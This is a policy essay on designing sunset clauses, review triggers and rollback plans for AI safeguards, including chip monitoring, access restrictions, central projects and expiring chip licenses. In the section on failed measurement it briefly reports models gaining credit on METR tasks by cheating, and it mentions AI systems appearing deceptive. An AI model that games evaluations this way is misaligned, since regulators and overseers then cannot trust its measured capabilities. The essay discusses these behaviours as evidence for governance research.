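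Tribe and Gudridge (2004) complain in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* that Ackerman's scheme leaves unclear what powers an emergency would confer, and dismiss it as "an interesting thought experiment". Vermeule (2006) argues in *Self-Defeating Proposals* that Ackerman's diagnosis rules out his remedy. It does seem odd to ask legislators who give way in a panic to adopt a rule that restrains them in one. The rule has a better chance in calm times, which is a reason to write renewal rules for AI powers before a disaster. Officials may also turn to other powers. A review of Ackerman's book in The New York Review of Books argues that his plan would not stop them from asserting extraordinary powers under other laws, and the order against Fable 5 did rest on existing export controls.

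High thresholds give control to a minority, which Cole considers unwise for decisions this important and unpredictable. At 80 percent, 21 senators or 88 representatives could end a measure. Ackerman had civil libertarians in mind, but an AI company could also end a safety rule by persuading only 88 representatives. For restrictions on companies, I expect 60 percent is about as high as a drafter can safely go. There is a stronger case for 70 percent for powers to search or monitor individuals, who rarely have lobbyists.

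Ackerman admits that his escalator would tempt the executive to hide embarrassing facts, because party loyalty would no longer be enough to win a renewal.

Legislators can make renewal harder without raising the majority:

- **Annual votes.** Britain's control orders passed every one of theirs. More frequent votes lower s only if the legislature treats them seriously, and they give e more chances to do harm.
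- **A cap on renewals.** The Roman Republic appointed about ninety dictators over three centuries for terms of at most six months, and Ackerman reports that none exceeded the limit. Britain's 2001 detention power also had a final date that no renewal could pass. A modern legislature can always enact a successor, as Britain did with control orders, so a cap forces it to pass a new law that members can amend. It also ends a useful measure unless someone finds time for that law.
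- **A separate vote.** Barring renewal through must-pass defense and spending bills should lower s considerably. But spending bills are the only way Congress has managed to renew the information-sharing law since 2025, so this rule has a high cost in e unless it comes with a guaranteed vote.
- **Renewal only with amendment.** This makes legislators respond to what they have learned. The changes can also go the wrong way, as when Australia broadened ASIO's questioning powers while renewing them in 2026.

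The last of these works better if the original law already contains the narrower version. A statute might let a simple majority renew a reporting duty for only the largest training runs, but require 60 percent to renew it in full. Nobody has to decide whether a late amendment narrows the measure, and opponents get something in return for not blocking renewal. The 2015 surveillance law would have been easier to pass under such a rule.

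### What may continue after the expiry date

Transition clauses differ mostly in how much they protect and for how long. Section 702's clause keeps existing authorizations, which can last up to a year, in force until they expire. The EU's rule has no limit, since revoking the Commission's powers leaves every delegated act already in force valid, according to the European Commission. A parliament that revoked the powers because it objected to the Commission's use of them would still have to repeal each act separately.

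The simplest protection is an outer date, which one sentence would be enough to set: "No order made under this act has effect more than 90 days after the act expires, whatever period the order states." Without it, officials can issue a year-long order shortly before the act expires and in practice postpone the expiry by about a year. The law could also forbid new orders after expiry, so that officials use the remaining period only to finish existing work.

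A short extension of this kind can repair an accidental lapse, and it adds only three months to the life of a harmful measure. The information-sharing law's first gap lasted six weeks, which 90 days would have covered. When a legislature is deadlocked, I think this is usually better than extending the whole term, because officials cannot use the extra time to apply the measure to new people or companies. A much longer extension of this kind raises s, since legislators feel little pressure to decide while everything continues as before.

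For an AI statute, the clause should treat different obligations differently. The limits below are illustrative.

| In force on the expiry date | After expiry | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report new training runs | Ends | None needed |
| Inquiry into a named incident | Continues | Six months |
| Ban on releasing a named model's weights | Continues, with a right to challenge it in court | Six months |
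| Duty to keep companies' reports confidential | Continues | As long as the government holds the reports |

The ban on releasing weights needs the most care, because nobody can recall a model released during a gap between bans. A general transition of 90 days might not be long enough for a legislature to replace a lapsed ban, so the table allows six months. Confidentiality should have no end date, because the companies relied on it when they handed over their data.

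### Whether a later law can remove the date

An ordinary law can remove a statute's sunset clause. Congress removed the clauses from fourteen PATRIOT Act provisions in 2006, and France removed them from four security powers in 2021. A new law can also override a renewal rule. If an AI statute required a 60 percent vote for renewal, a later Congress could extend the measure by passing a new law with the majority that any other bill needs. Tribe and Gudridge also see a constitutional problem with a statute that fixes supermajority voting rules for Congress. A chamber could put the requirement in its own rules instead, but it could change those too.

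A constitution can bind a legislature more firmly. South Africa's constitution, which Cole names as the inspiration for Ackerman's plan, requires the votes of at least 60 percent of the National Assembly for every extension of a state of emergency after the first. Albert and Roznai point out in *Emergency Unamendability* that some constitutions cannot be amended during an emergency. This stops leaders from using a crisis to rewrite the rules, but it also prevents changes that a country might need to respond. Few countries are likely to amend their constitutions for a reporting rule on AI training. An amendment would make more sense for a central project, which could outlast every ordinary check on it.

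In an ordinary statute, the expiry date and the majority required for renewal work as public commitments. Legislators can break them, but only in a recorded vote, and opponents can point to what the government promised. Such commitments had some force in Australia in 2026, when the government gave up trying to make ASIO's questioning powers permanent. A drafter can strengthen them by stating in the law why the date was chosen and what evidence was missing when the law passed.

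### A sunset on limits to regulation

A ban on regulation can also have an expiry date. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would override, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said the bill would displace a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, with state attorneys general still able to enforce the federal standards.

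Supporters want one national standard. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the bill would turn the current floor under state AI laws into a federal ceiling. The draft would, however, add a requirement that developers with annual revenue above $500 million publish how they assess catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations.

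Here the expiry date protects people who want more regulation. If Congress does nothing for three years, the states get their authority back, so the gridlock that threatens useful safeguards would help the states. This version is much easier to defend than the ten-year and five-year bans that Congress considered in 2025. But three years is still long enough for nine doublings at one every four months, and the states could not respond to anything that happened in model development during that time.

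Pre-emption may also have a high chance of renewal. AI companies that dislike a reporting rule have to win a vote to repeal it or wait for it to lapse. They would have to win a vote to keep pre-emption, and by then they would have had three years to get used to a single set of rules. The states, whose laws would be pre-empted, have no vote in Congress.

The drafters have since split most of the package into smaller bills. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven passed the House Science Committee in July but none had reached the House floor by September 17. The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte said the pieces could come back together in one bill for a vote in December. If they did, members would have no separate vote on pre-emption unless House leaders allowed one.

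The federal law would also need to specify what happens to existing state rules after three years. A pre-empted state law normally stays on the books, and a state can usually enforce it again once pre-emption ends. But a state that has dismissed the officials who enforced its AI law will not be ready to do so immediately. If the federal law does not specify whether the revived rules apply to models trained in the meantime, companies and states would have to settle that in court.

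## Choosing review triggers and reviewers

Legislators can't vote well on renewal without good evidence, and a measure can go wrong long before it expires. Review triggers address both problems. A trigger can be a date, an event such as a security breach, or a measurement that crosses a set threshold.

### Dates, events and thresholds

A date is the easiest trigger to observe, but the people who run a measure can prepare for it. An agency might behave carefully just before a review, or supply its evidence too late for anyone to read, as the British government did with its figures on terrorism notices in 2016. Dates work better for loosening safeguards than for tightening them. A measure can end on a date without proof that the danger has passed, but if the danger grows faster than expected, tighter safeguards may be needed before the date arrives.

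AI agents breaking into another company's systems could trigger a review. The company running the agents often has the best evidence and a reason to call the incident minor. A government can abuse the same trigger by treating a frightening incident as proof that it needs a power it already wanted. Defining the event in advance limits both problems, especially if victims and employees can report it, not just the developer.

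A measure that reduces one risk but increases another needs event triggers for both risks. For example, an AI-assisted attack on a hospital is a reason to tighten access to a model, and a leak of the chip readings that companies gave a monitoring office is a reason to suspend their collection. Years without incidents are not strong enough evidence to justify loosening any measure.

A measured threshold can take effect before anyone is harmed. The abandoned US reporting rule set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations of training computation, and developers and their cloud providers know how much a training run uses. But a developer could avoid the threshold by stopping just short of it or by training a smaller model on a larger one's output. The threshold also becomes outdated. Kolt and colleagues describe how reasoning models gained new abilities from extra computation while answering questions,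 which a limit on training computation doesn't count. As chips get cheaper, the same threshold may start to cover many harmless companies.

A chip-monitoring law could combine all three kinds. The numbers here are illustrative.

| Trigger | Who observes it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Two years after the law starts | Everyone | The law ends unless legislators renew it |
| Smugglers get a large shipment past the checks | Customs officers and chip makers | The office may widen its checks for 90 days |
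| Companies' readings leak | The companies, or an inspector from outside the office | Collection stops until the reviewer reports |
| The law covers more than thirty companies | Anyone who reads a public register | The office must raise the line or justify it |

### If-then commitments

Winter and Bullock favor if-then commitments, which Holden Karnofsky helped develop in 2023 and explains in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under these commitments, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are.

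Karnofsky's main example of a tripwire capability is a model's ability to guide a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. The person would have a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The tripwire might be a better than 10 percent chance of success. If a model crossed it, a developer could offer the model only where determined users reliably fail to get such advice, and store it only where terrorists are highly unlikely to steal the weights. A developer who could not do both should not keep the model.

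These commitments can appeal to people who disagree about how close the danger is. Those who think it is close expect strong safeguards soon, while those who think it is remote expect to do little more than testing. Sunset clauses can appeal to doubters for a similar reason.

Most if-then commitments specify when to add safeguards but not when to remove them. The only exit Karnofsky describes is an "escape clause" that lets a developer stop complying if a noncompliant rival is close to building more capable models. Because that condition depends on competition, it could apply just when the danger is greatest. Anthropic's 2026 revision of its pause pledge used similar reasoning.

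The gap probably exists partly because people wrote these commitments for a danger they expected to grow. It is also hard to prove that a capable model is harmless. Most tests are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably not dangerous, but one that passes may or may not be. Karnofsky doubts that anyone can ever completely rule out a dangerous capability, because better prompting or new tools might reveal it. If a developer has to prove a capable model harmless before removing a safeguard, the safeguard may never end.

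Karnofsky's own account of the biological risk suggests a better condition for removing a safeguard. He notes that the danger depends on the outside world as well as the model, and that strict enough controls on materials or DNA synthesis could make a weapon infeasible even with expert advice. A commitment could therefore loosen access restrictions by one step, without requiring proof that the model lacks dangerous knowledge, if all suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders and a test team using the model still can't obtain what it needs.

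If-then commitments are less useful against power concentration. Karnofsky designed them for a small number of distinct catastrophes, and thinks risks that build up through many smaller incidents may be better handled by noticing and reacting to them. Officials usually abuse a safeguard gradually, for example by refusing one license and then inspecting one company more often than its rivals. No single threshold catches this, so an outsider needs to review the safeguard regularly.

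Crossing a threshold does not guarantee action either. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists promises people might have made in 2020, such as pausing development if AI systems seemed deceptive, and argues that systems have now met or nearly met every condition. Nobody made those promises, and a list written afterward can be chosen to fit what happened. But people do get used to a capability as it approaches, which is a good reason to write down early what will happen when a threshold is crossed.

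### When the measurement fails

Regulators may be unable to tell when a model has reached a trigger based on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A law could, for example, require extra safeguards once a model's time horizon reaches 40 hours, a typical working week. But in May 2026 METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so regulators could not have used the test to tell whether a model had reached 40.

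METR's June 2026 time horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored cheating, where a model gets credit without doing the task as intended. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. The two differ by a factor of about 25, or roughly a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. If a 40-hour time horizon had triggered extra safeguards, the scoring rule alone would have decided whether OpenAI needed them. OpenAI could reasonably argue that cheating isn't real ability, and a regulator worried about misalignment could reply that cheating is itself a warning sign.

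Karnofsky warns that test results can also mislead because a model may look weak when testers prompt it badly, or strong when it has memorized similar problems. He suggests a buffer, with safeguards starting when tests show that a capability is near. This works best if progress is smooth, but it can be sudden. Kolt and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 solved more than 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, when earlier models had solved 2 percent. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to resist AI for several years.

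A statute that relies on a test should therefore have an outside reviewer set the scoring rules before the test begins, and it should say what happens if the test stops working. Treating a broken test as if the threshold had been crossed gives the most protection against misuse and misalignment, but it would let officials extend their powers by neglecting to fix the test. A reasonable compromise is to keep existing safeguards for 90 days while the reviewer chooses a new test. If there is still no usable test by then, the legislature should have to decide.

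### The French video surveillance trial

In May 2023 France passed a law authorizing a trial of AI software that analyzes security camera images in real time. The law was prompted by the 2024 Paris Olympics but covered any sports, leisure or cultural event at particular risk of terrorism or serious violence. The software looked for eight things, including abandoned objects, weapons, fires and people entering forbidden areas. The law banned facial recognition and set an end date of March 31, 2025. The government had to give Parliament an evaluation three months before that date.

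A decree assigned the evaluation to a committee with an independent chair, thirteen outside members and ten representatives of the services involved, including the police and the rail operators. The committee reported in *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d’images légalement collectées* (Comité d’évaluation, 2025) that the software was generally good at detecting people in forbidden areas or moving the wrong way, uneven with abandoned objects and very poor with fires and falls. Its alerts led to very few interventions. The committee found no breach of the law, but warned that people could get used to this kind of surveillance. It left politicians to decide whether to end, extend or keep the system.

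The Sénat's *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée* (2025) counts one intervention by the Paris police and seven by the national railway from 47 deployments. These used about 800 cameras and cost about €0.9 million, or roughly €110,000 per intervention. The senators objected that interventions are not the only measure of success, because an alert can help a camera operator even if nobody is sent. The Olympics were also a poor test, since so many officers were on the ground that the software could add little.

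In February 2025 the senators concluded that the results were too limited to justify either keeping the system permanently or abandoning it, and recommended an extension. La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group that opposes the technology, reports that Parliament added an extension to a transport security bill, and that the Constitutional Council struck it down in April because it was unrelated to the original bill. By then the end date had passed, and the trial appears to have lapsed for at least six months.

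Parliament then extended the trial to December 31, 2027 in a law on the 2030 Winter Olympics. One speaker on the bill noted that the new dates did not cover those Games, according to a committee record of the Assemblée nationale. In May 2026 the Senate voted to extend the trial again, to December 31, 2030, according to Public Sénat's *le Sénat prolonge et étend le recours à la vidéosurveillance algorithmique*. Marie-Pierre de la Gontrie, a Socialist senator, accused the government of making the system permanent in disguise despite its mixed results. Interior Minister Laurent Nuñez called the system indispensable for operators who watch many screens at once.

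In the lower house, the government had to restore the extension by amendment, and opposition members tried and failed to keep the 2027 date. According to a proposal filed in the Assemblée nationale, they argued that no evaluation had convincingly shown that the system works. Başhoruz (2026) reports in *France : le Conseil constitutionnel valide l’essentiel du projet de loi RIPOST* that the Constitutional Council approved almost all of the law in August. The transport minister named the Gare du Nord in Paris, Marseille's main station and airports as possible sites.

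The new law also allows the software around buildings and public places that are at particular risk, not only at events. Authorizations there can last three months and be renewed for as long as the threat continues, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026). The group says it is unclear whether the evaluation committee will continue. The government's amendment in the Assemblée nationale included a loosening trigger, under which officials must suspend an authorization once its conditions no longer apply. But the officials who want the cameras would presumably also judge whether the conditions still apply.

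A trial planned for less than two years can now run for more than seven and a half. The first extension was defensible, because the trial had been short and the Senate report proposed ways to improve it. The second is harder to defend, because the Senate voted for it 19 months before the first extension was due to end. The 2023 law set an end date, an evaluator and a reporting deadline, but it did not say what result would end the trial, and a trial that is extended whatever the result has no option value. The law could have required the software to be dropped for any task, such as detecting fires, that it performed badly in a second evaluation.

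### What an effective reviewer needs

Reviewers need access to secret data. The French committee visited control rooms and interviewed operators, but the Paris police did not tell it in time about some Olympic sites, including the Palace of Versailles. The services it was evaluating also supplied the statistics. In the United States, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could reject the government's claims about telephone records because it examined the cases behind them. A reviewer of an AI safeguard should be able to test a restricted model, read the original monitoring reports and interview staff without their managers. It also needs the authority to publish a summary. Congress is still debating Section 702 without the surveillance court's unpublished 2026 opinion.

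Every reviewer who can see companies' chip readings is another person who could leak or misuse them, so the statute should limit how many people have access and require a log of what each person opens.

**Independence from the operator.** Operators know things that outsiders don't, which is a reason to have them testify but not to make them members of the review committee. The French committee chose its performance indicators after consulting the services it was evaluating, all of which wanted the system to continue. The senators recommended protecting the committee's independence by law. Independent reviewers may be harder to find in AI, because many people who can judge a technical evaluation have worked for AI companies. The government operates a licensing office, so the minister in charge of the office should not appoint its reviewers or control their budget.

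Reviewers should publish their report at least six months before a measure expires, without needing a ministry to release it. It would also be better to appoint them before the measure starts, so they can record conditions beforehand. The French evaluation was due by the end of December 2024, but the committee was still visiting sites on January 6. It had also started late. The interior minister appointed its members in June 2024, about five weeks before the Olympics and after officials had chosen the software suppliers. A member of parliament later complained that the results had not been easy to obtain, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du lundi 02 février 2026* (2026).

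A reporting duty can lapse if nothing happens when no report appears. The French government was supposed to report to the data protection authority on the local commissions that oversee video surveillance. It had not written a report since 2013, and a later bill removed the duty, as a committee record of the Assemblée nationale shows. Britain's 2001 detention law attached a consequence to its reviewers' report, but a debate in Parliament was enough to avoid it.

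If the review report on an AI safeguard is missing, the statute could bar the operator from issuing new orders until the report is published, while existing restrictions on a dangerous model could stay in force until their ordinary expiry date. Ending the whole measure would be riskier, because a government that wanted to get rid of a safeguard could leave the reviewers' seats empty. The statute should let another body, such as the national audit office, fill empty seats after 30 days.

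### Review duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has many review duties, but only the European Commission can act on them. The Commission reviews the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses every year and the Act's governance every four years, according to Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*. Under Article 112, the Commission "may" propose changes for reasons including technological breakthroughs and new risks to health or fundamental rights, but it does not have to.

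Schrepel compared eight EU digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024 and found that all of them let only the Commission initiate revisions. Six contain phrases such as "where appropriate" that make reviews easier to avoid. He wants national authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups to be able to start a review when a predetermined threshold is met. This would help when the Commission is slow or has an interest in its own rules, but companies could use it to overwhelm a regulator with requests. Limiting each body to one request a year would reduce that risk, and a request should start a review without itself changing the rule.

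The Act does let the Commission take a use off the high-risk list if the use no longer poses significant risks and removing it would not lower overall protection. Kolt and colleagues note that it is unclear what information would lead the Commission to add or remove a use. They don't necessarily see this as a defect, because very detailed rules can't anticipate everything. A law could specify the evidence the Commission must consider and still leave the decision to its judgment.

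### Documents that state when they stop being valid

Some recent proposals would put the review triggers in the governing document itself. In *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, Zietsman (2026) argues that AI governance documents, from company policies to a model's standing instructions, should each list the events that end their validity, set a maximum period of validity and name the person responsible for checking them again.

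His model is aviation, where developers must qualify certain software tools before using them to certify aircraft software. A tool stays qualified as long as it and its conditions of use remain the same. A change to either triggers a new review, without anyone having to prove that the old approval has become unsafe. If the conditions change, the applicant has to show that the new ones are equivalent. If the tool itself changes, it has to be requalified, with an analysis of how much earlier work still counts.

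Zietsman says no current AI governance instrument includes such a statement. He is promoting his own framework, PromptQ, so the claim deserves some caution. It also applies only to individual documents, since statutes with expiry dates are common. He acknowledges that the US Food and Drug Administration comes close by letting makers of AI medical devices specify in advance which changes require a new submission.

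A statute could state the assumptions behind a safeguard and require a review if one of them fails. Chip monitoring, for example, rests on the assumption that training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialized chips. If someone trained a comparable model on ordinary consumer machines, the monitoring office would have 90 days to show that its work was still useful, or it would have to stop. This trigger could end a measure that no longer works, even if the danger has grown. It suits a monitoring office better than a ban on releasing model weights, because weights released during a mistaken lapse could not be recalled.

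## Planning the rollback of monitoring, access restrictions and central projects

When a safeguard loses its legal basis, officials must stop running it, but the database, the list of approved users and the computing cluster still exist. Someone has to delete them, open them up or hand them over, and that person often works for the office that is about to close.

Any harm that continues reduces the value of an expiry date. The model used earlier assumed that a harmful measure does no further damage once it lapses. Suppose instead that a share r of the harm continues. The value of the temporary measure is then:

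q(1−e)G − (1−q)[s + (1−s)r]L

With the original numbers and a perfect sunset, that value is 5 if none of the harm continues, 2 if a fifth does, and zero if a third does. A sunset clause with exactly the right term and renewal rule can therefore still gain nothing if the rollback fails.

### Monitoring and the fate of the telephone records

A closed monitoring office leaves behind stored data, the equipment that collected it, analysts who know how to read it, and any models trained on it. The US telephone records program, which Congress ended in 2015, provides the best record of what happens to stored data.

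Congress did not decide what should happen to the records the government already held. Michael Mosman, a surveillance court judge, observed that no provision of the new law "dictates any particular disposition" of them, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The government announced that summer that it would destroy them "as soon as possible" (The Intercept, 2015), but it did not do so until eight years later.

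Lawsuits against the program caused the delay. The surveillance court's rules required the NSA to destroy records after five years, but in March 2014 Jeffrey White, a federal judge in California, ordered the government to preserve records that the plaintiffs might need as evidence. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Jewel v. National Security Agency*, the surveillance court resolved the conflict by suspending the five-year rule for these records and barring the NSA from using them for any purpose. Intelligence analysts lost access on November 28, 2015, according to the official notice *Minimization Procedures Applicable to the Retention of Bulk Metadata*. Technical staff could still open the records to preserve them and, until the end of February 2016, to check the accuracy of the replacement system.

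In September 2023 the two sides in one of the lawsuits agreed on how to end it. Judge White signed the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Vacating Preservation Order* (2023), which left the government free to destroy the records. On December 14 the US Department of Justice's *Government Defendants' Notice of Dismissal* (2023) affirmed that the government had destroyed the remaining records, except for intelligence reports already sent to other agencies, the search results behind those reports, and summaries that technical staff wrote while checking the new system.

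That notice is two pages long, signed by one government lawyer, and names nobody who checked the destruction. It also ended the case, so the plaintiffs permanently gave up their claims in return for the government's assurance. That assurance is probably true, since lawyers who mislead a federal judge risk serious penalties. But an operator that certifies its own deletion can be mistaken, as the NSA was with the replacement system.

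The NSA deleted that system's records in 2018 because it could not tell which of them were inaccurate. Two senators asked for an independent review. The resulting *Report on the Review of the National Security Agency/Central Security Service's Deletion* (NSA Office of the Inspector General, 2019) found that the deletion had generally worked, but that some material remained in one database because the agency had wrongly assumed that automatic settings would remove it. The NSA deleted this too, and told the surveillance court that it had found a small number of "remnants" in further examinations of its own.

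A larger weakness of the review was that the inspector general's staff could not search the NSA's systems themselves, so they checked only the databases on a list that the agency had certified as complete. The agency had also told analysts to look for the records in their personal files and working papers. It did not ask them to report what they found, so nobody knows whether they looked or how much they deleted.

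Rules that relied on the operator's judgment did even less. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reports that the NSA had to promptly destroy any record it judged to contain no foreign intelligence, but destroyed none under this rule. A fixed deletion period is safer. For chip monitoring, a law could require the office to delete each company's readings after 90 days and keep only national totals, unless the readings are needed for an open inquiry.

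Lawsuits need a separate arrangement, because companies that accuse the agency of abuse will want the readings as evidence. A court or an audit office could hold a sealed copy, so that the agency itself doesn't have to keep the data.

Equipment is usually easier to retire. *Statement of Chairman Adam Klein* notes that the NSA decommissioned the machines that gathered phone records from the companies. Monitoring circuits inside a chip are harder to remove, because no owner will take apart a working data center to get them out.

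Models trained on monitoring data can remain after officials delete the data. A program that predicts which data centers are hiding large training runs still contains much of the information in the readings it was trained on. There is a precedent for deleting both data and models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, delete face recognition models it had built from users' photos. An AI monitoring law could impose the same duty, but only if the monitoring office logs from the start which data went into each model.

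### Access restrictions and trusted-access programs

A company can lift an access restriction by changing a setting. But by then, approved users have had a head start, other people have missed the chance to build skills with the model, and the company or a government office holds a file on everyone who applied.

Developers restricted access in two main ways in 2026. In a trusted-access program, the developer admits named organizations after vetting them, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and limited Mythos 5 to approved partners.

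The government suspended both models with an order that did not list what the company had to fix before access could return. The four commitments that Anthropic published on Fable 5's return also do not cover when the group allowed to use Mythos 5 should grow.

A company that commits to opening a model after six months may find in the fifth month that the model is more dangerous than it thought. It could instead commit to deciding whether to open the model and publishing its reasons. The table sketches such a commitment for a model that is good at finding software flaws, using illustrative numbers.

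| Stage | Who has access | What forces a decision on the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Government testers and makers of widely used software | The makers have fixed the serious flaws the model found, or 90 days have passed |
| 2 | Any security team or university laboratory that passes a standard identity check | An outside team can't get around the safeguards in a fixed number of attempts |
| 3 | Everyone, with safeguards | A comparable model is freely available, which prompts a review of the remaining limits |

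The last condition, that a comparable model is publicly available, matters most for power concentration. Once anyone can download a model that finds the same flaws, limiting access to a list of approved companies protects nobody and mainly favors those companies. Defining "comparable" would cause disputes because the developer will usually see its own model as special, so an outside tester should make the comparison.

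While a restriction lasts, a developer can reduce the head start it gives approved users. It can admit every organization that meets a published standard, so that a hospital's security team qualifies on the same terms as a large bank's. It can also require approved users to share what they learn about defending their systems. Excluded researchers could receive free use of the model for some months after it opens. None of these measures makes up for the time a student loses by working with weaker tools for a year.

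The applicants' files need their own deletion schedule. They may describe a firm's security weaknesses and staff, and a thief could use them to find people with access to a dangerous model. But deleting every file on the day the program ends would destroy evidence that rejected applicants might need to challenge a refusal. The company could delete approved applications then and pass refused ones to an outside custodian for, say, two years.

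### Central projects

A central AI project leaves behind model weights, computing clusters, staff and secrets when it ends. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for winding one down, because its work continued under a new agency. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over its laboratories and factories at the start of 1947, and the law that created the commission kept nuclear research secret. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs, still works on nuclear weapons.

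Computing clusters are the simplest to return, because a government can sell or lease them in separate lots to several buyers. Selling them all to the richest bidder would only move the concentration of computing power from a public body to a private one.

A central project's contracts should not bar staff from working for rivals after it closes. The project could also keep paying their salaries for a few months so that they don't all go to the one company that is hiring.

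A central project's documents stay secret unless somebody reviews them. The project's founding law could instead make them public after a fixed period, except for those that an outside panel votes to withhold. Automatic release is risky when a document describes, for example, how to get past a model's safeguards, so the panel would need enough time and technical skill to read the documents.

Any plan for model weights has to trade off misuse against power concentration. Publishing the weights ends the monopoly but also gives them to terrorists. Licensing copies to several companies restores some competition but gives thieves more places to steal from. Deleting the weights would waste a very expensive asset, and nobody could be sure every copy was gone, since a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up one terabyte and fits on a drive smaller than a phone. Outside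 custody, with several parties each holding part of the key, avoids the worst of these outcomes, but the powerful system still exists and its custodians control it.

### How Intelsat's founders made it provisional

It may be easier to prevent a central project from becoming permanent than to dismantle it. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar give an example in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought. Intelsat was an international body that owned the first global communications satellite system. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in August 1964 under interim agreements that obliged the US government to convene negotiations on definitive ones later.

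The interim terms favored the Americans. Comsat, a private company that Congress had set up, managed the system. Votes depended on usage, and the US started with 60.1 percent and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5 percent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the US votes plus another 12.5 percent. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 percent between them, so some Europeans had to agree. After 60 days without agreement, the extra share fell to 8.5 percent for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, so Europe could delay them but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

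Talks on the definitive agreements began in February 1969, and the new terms took effect in February 1973. The new terms capped the US vote at 40 percent however much it used the system, moved management from Comsat to Intelsat itself by 1979, and created a procedure for regional satellite systems, which the interim terms had ruled out.

In 1964 the US had most of the leverage. It led in satellite technology and had the rockets, and Comsat raised $200 million from investors. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but saw that they could not. They accepted American control in exchange for the promise to renegotiate, because everyone expected the technological gap to narrow. The US also needed other countries to host ground stations and to agree to reserve radio frequencies, in an international body where each country had one vote. The US knew its position would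 weaken, so it tried to prolong the interim terms for as long as possible.

It had some success. The interim terms lasted eight and a half years, and the parties spent the last four negotiating the replacement. Delay favored the side that already had control. A provisional AI project would need the founding operator to lose something for each month the final terms are late, such as a share of its votes or its right to start new training runs.

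The bigger difficulty is that AI might widen the power gap between the US and its allies. Allies have leverage over the US today because Taiwan's TSMC makes the most advanced chips, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands. MacAskill and Hadshar concede that this could change once the US owns enough chips. A project that no longer needs its partners, and whose models improve its own research, has little reason to honor a promise to renegotiate. The renegotiation should therefore start early, while the project still needs chips that its partners can refuse to supply.

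MacAskill's later design, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, tries to avoid locking in major decisions. AGI here means AI that matches the most capable humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work. He also thinks most of the benefit comes from a project with a monopoly on developing AGI, provided that it limits the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. These aims are in tension because a project with a real monopoly would face none of the competitive pressure that Intelsat faced before its privatization in 2001. Intelsat competed with domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and undersea fiber-optic cables in the 1990s.

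### Expiring chip licenses and the people who hold the keys

Engineers could build part of an expiry date into the chips themselves. One design, which researchers call offline licensing, would work as follows:

1. The manufacturer adds a small protected component to each chip, with a license for a fixed amount of computation.
2. The component counts down as the chip works.
3. Before the license runs out, the owner asks a licensing body for another, and the body signs it with a secret digital key.
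4. The component checks the signature. Without a valid new license, the chip slows down or stops.

The owner does not have to report what the chip was computing, so the design threatens privacy less than monitoring does. But if the licensing law lapsed and the office closed, data centers across the world would fail one after another. Legislators facing that prospect would almost certainly extend the law, whatever they thought of it, so s would be close to 1.

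To avoid this, the licensing body could sign a permanent license for every chip at the start and deposit it with outside trustees, who would publish it on the expiry date. Chip makers already use one-time fuses to fix settings permanently, and a fuse could record that a chip no longer needs licenses. This would be one of the few forms of rollback that later officials could not reverse without replacing the hardware. The serious risk is that anyone who stole the permanent licenses early could free every chip at once, so releasing them should require several trustees to act together.

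Requiring several parties to approve ordinary licenses also limits their abuse. If k of n key holders must sign, any n−k+1 of them can stop the chips by refusing.

| Rule for renewing licenses | Holders needed to keep chips running | Holders needed to stop them |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1 | 1 |
| Two of three | 2 | 2 |
| Three of three | 3 | 1 |
| Three of five | 3 | 3 |

Vitalik Buterin's essay *d/acc: one year later*, as summarized by Coinlive, recommends legal liability for AI harms and, as a second strategy, a global "soft pause" on industrial hardware in an emergency. The pause would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. In a more advanced version, large AI chips would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running, and at least one of those bodies would have no military ties. Each signature would authorize either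 all the chips or none of them.

The single license for all chips is the best protection in the plan. A body that licenses chips one at a time can ruin a company it dislikes by answering its requests slowly, and spare those it favors. With a single license, the body can only stop everyone, including itself. But this also means it cannot stop one reckless developer without cutting off hospitals and weather services that use the same kind of chip.

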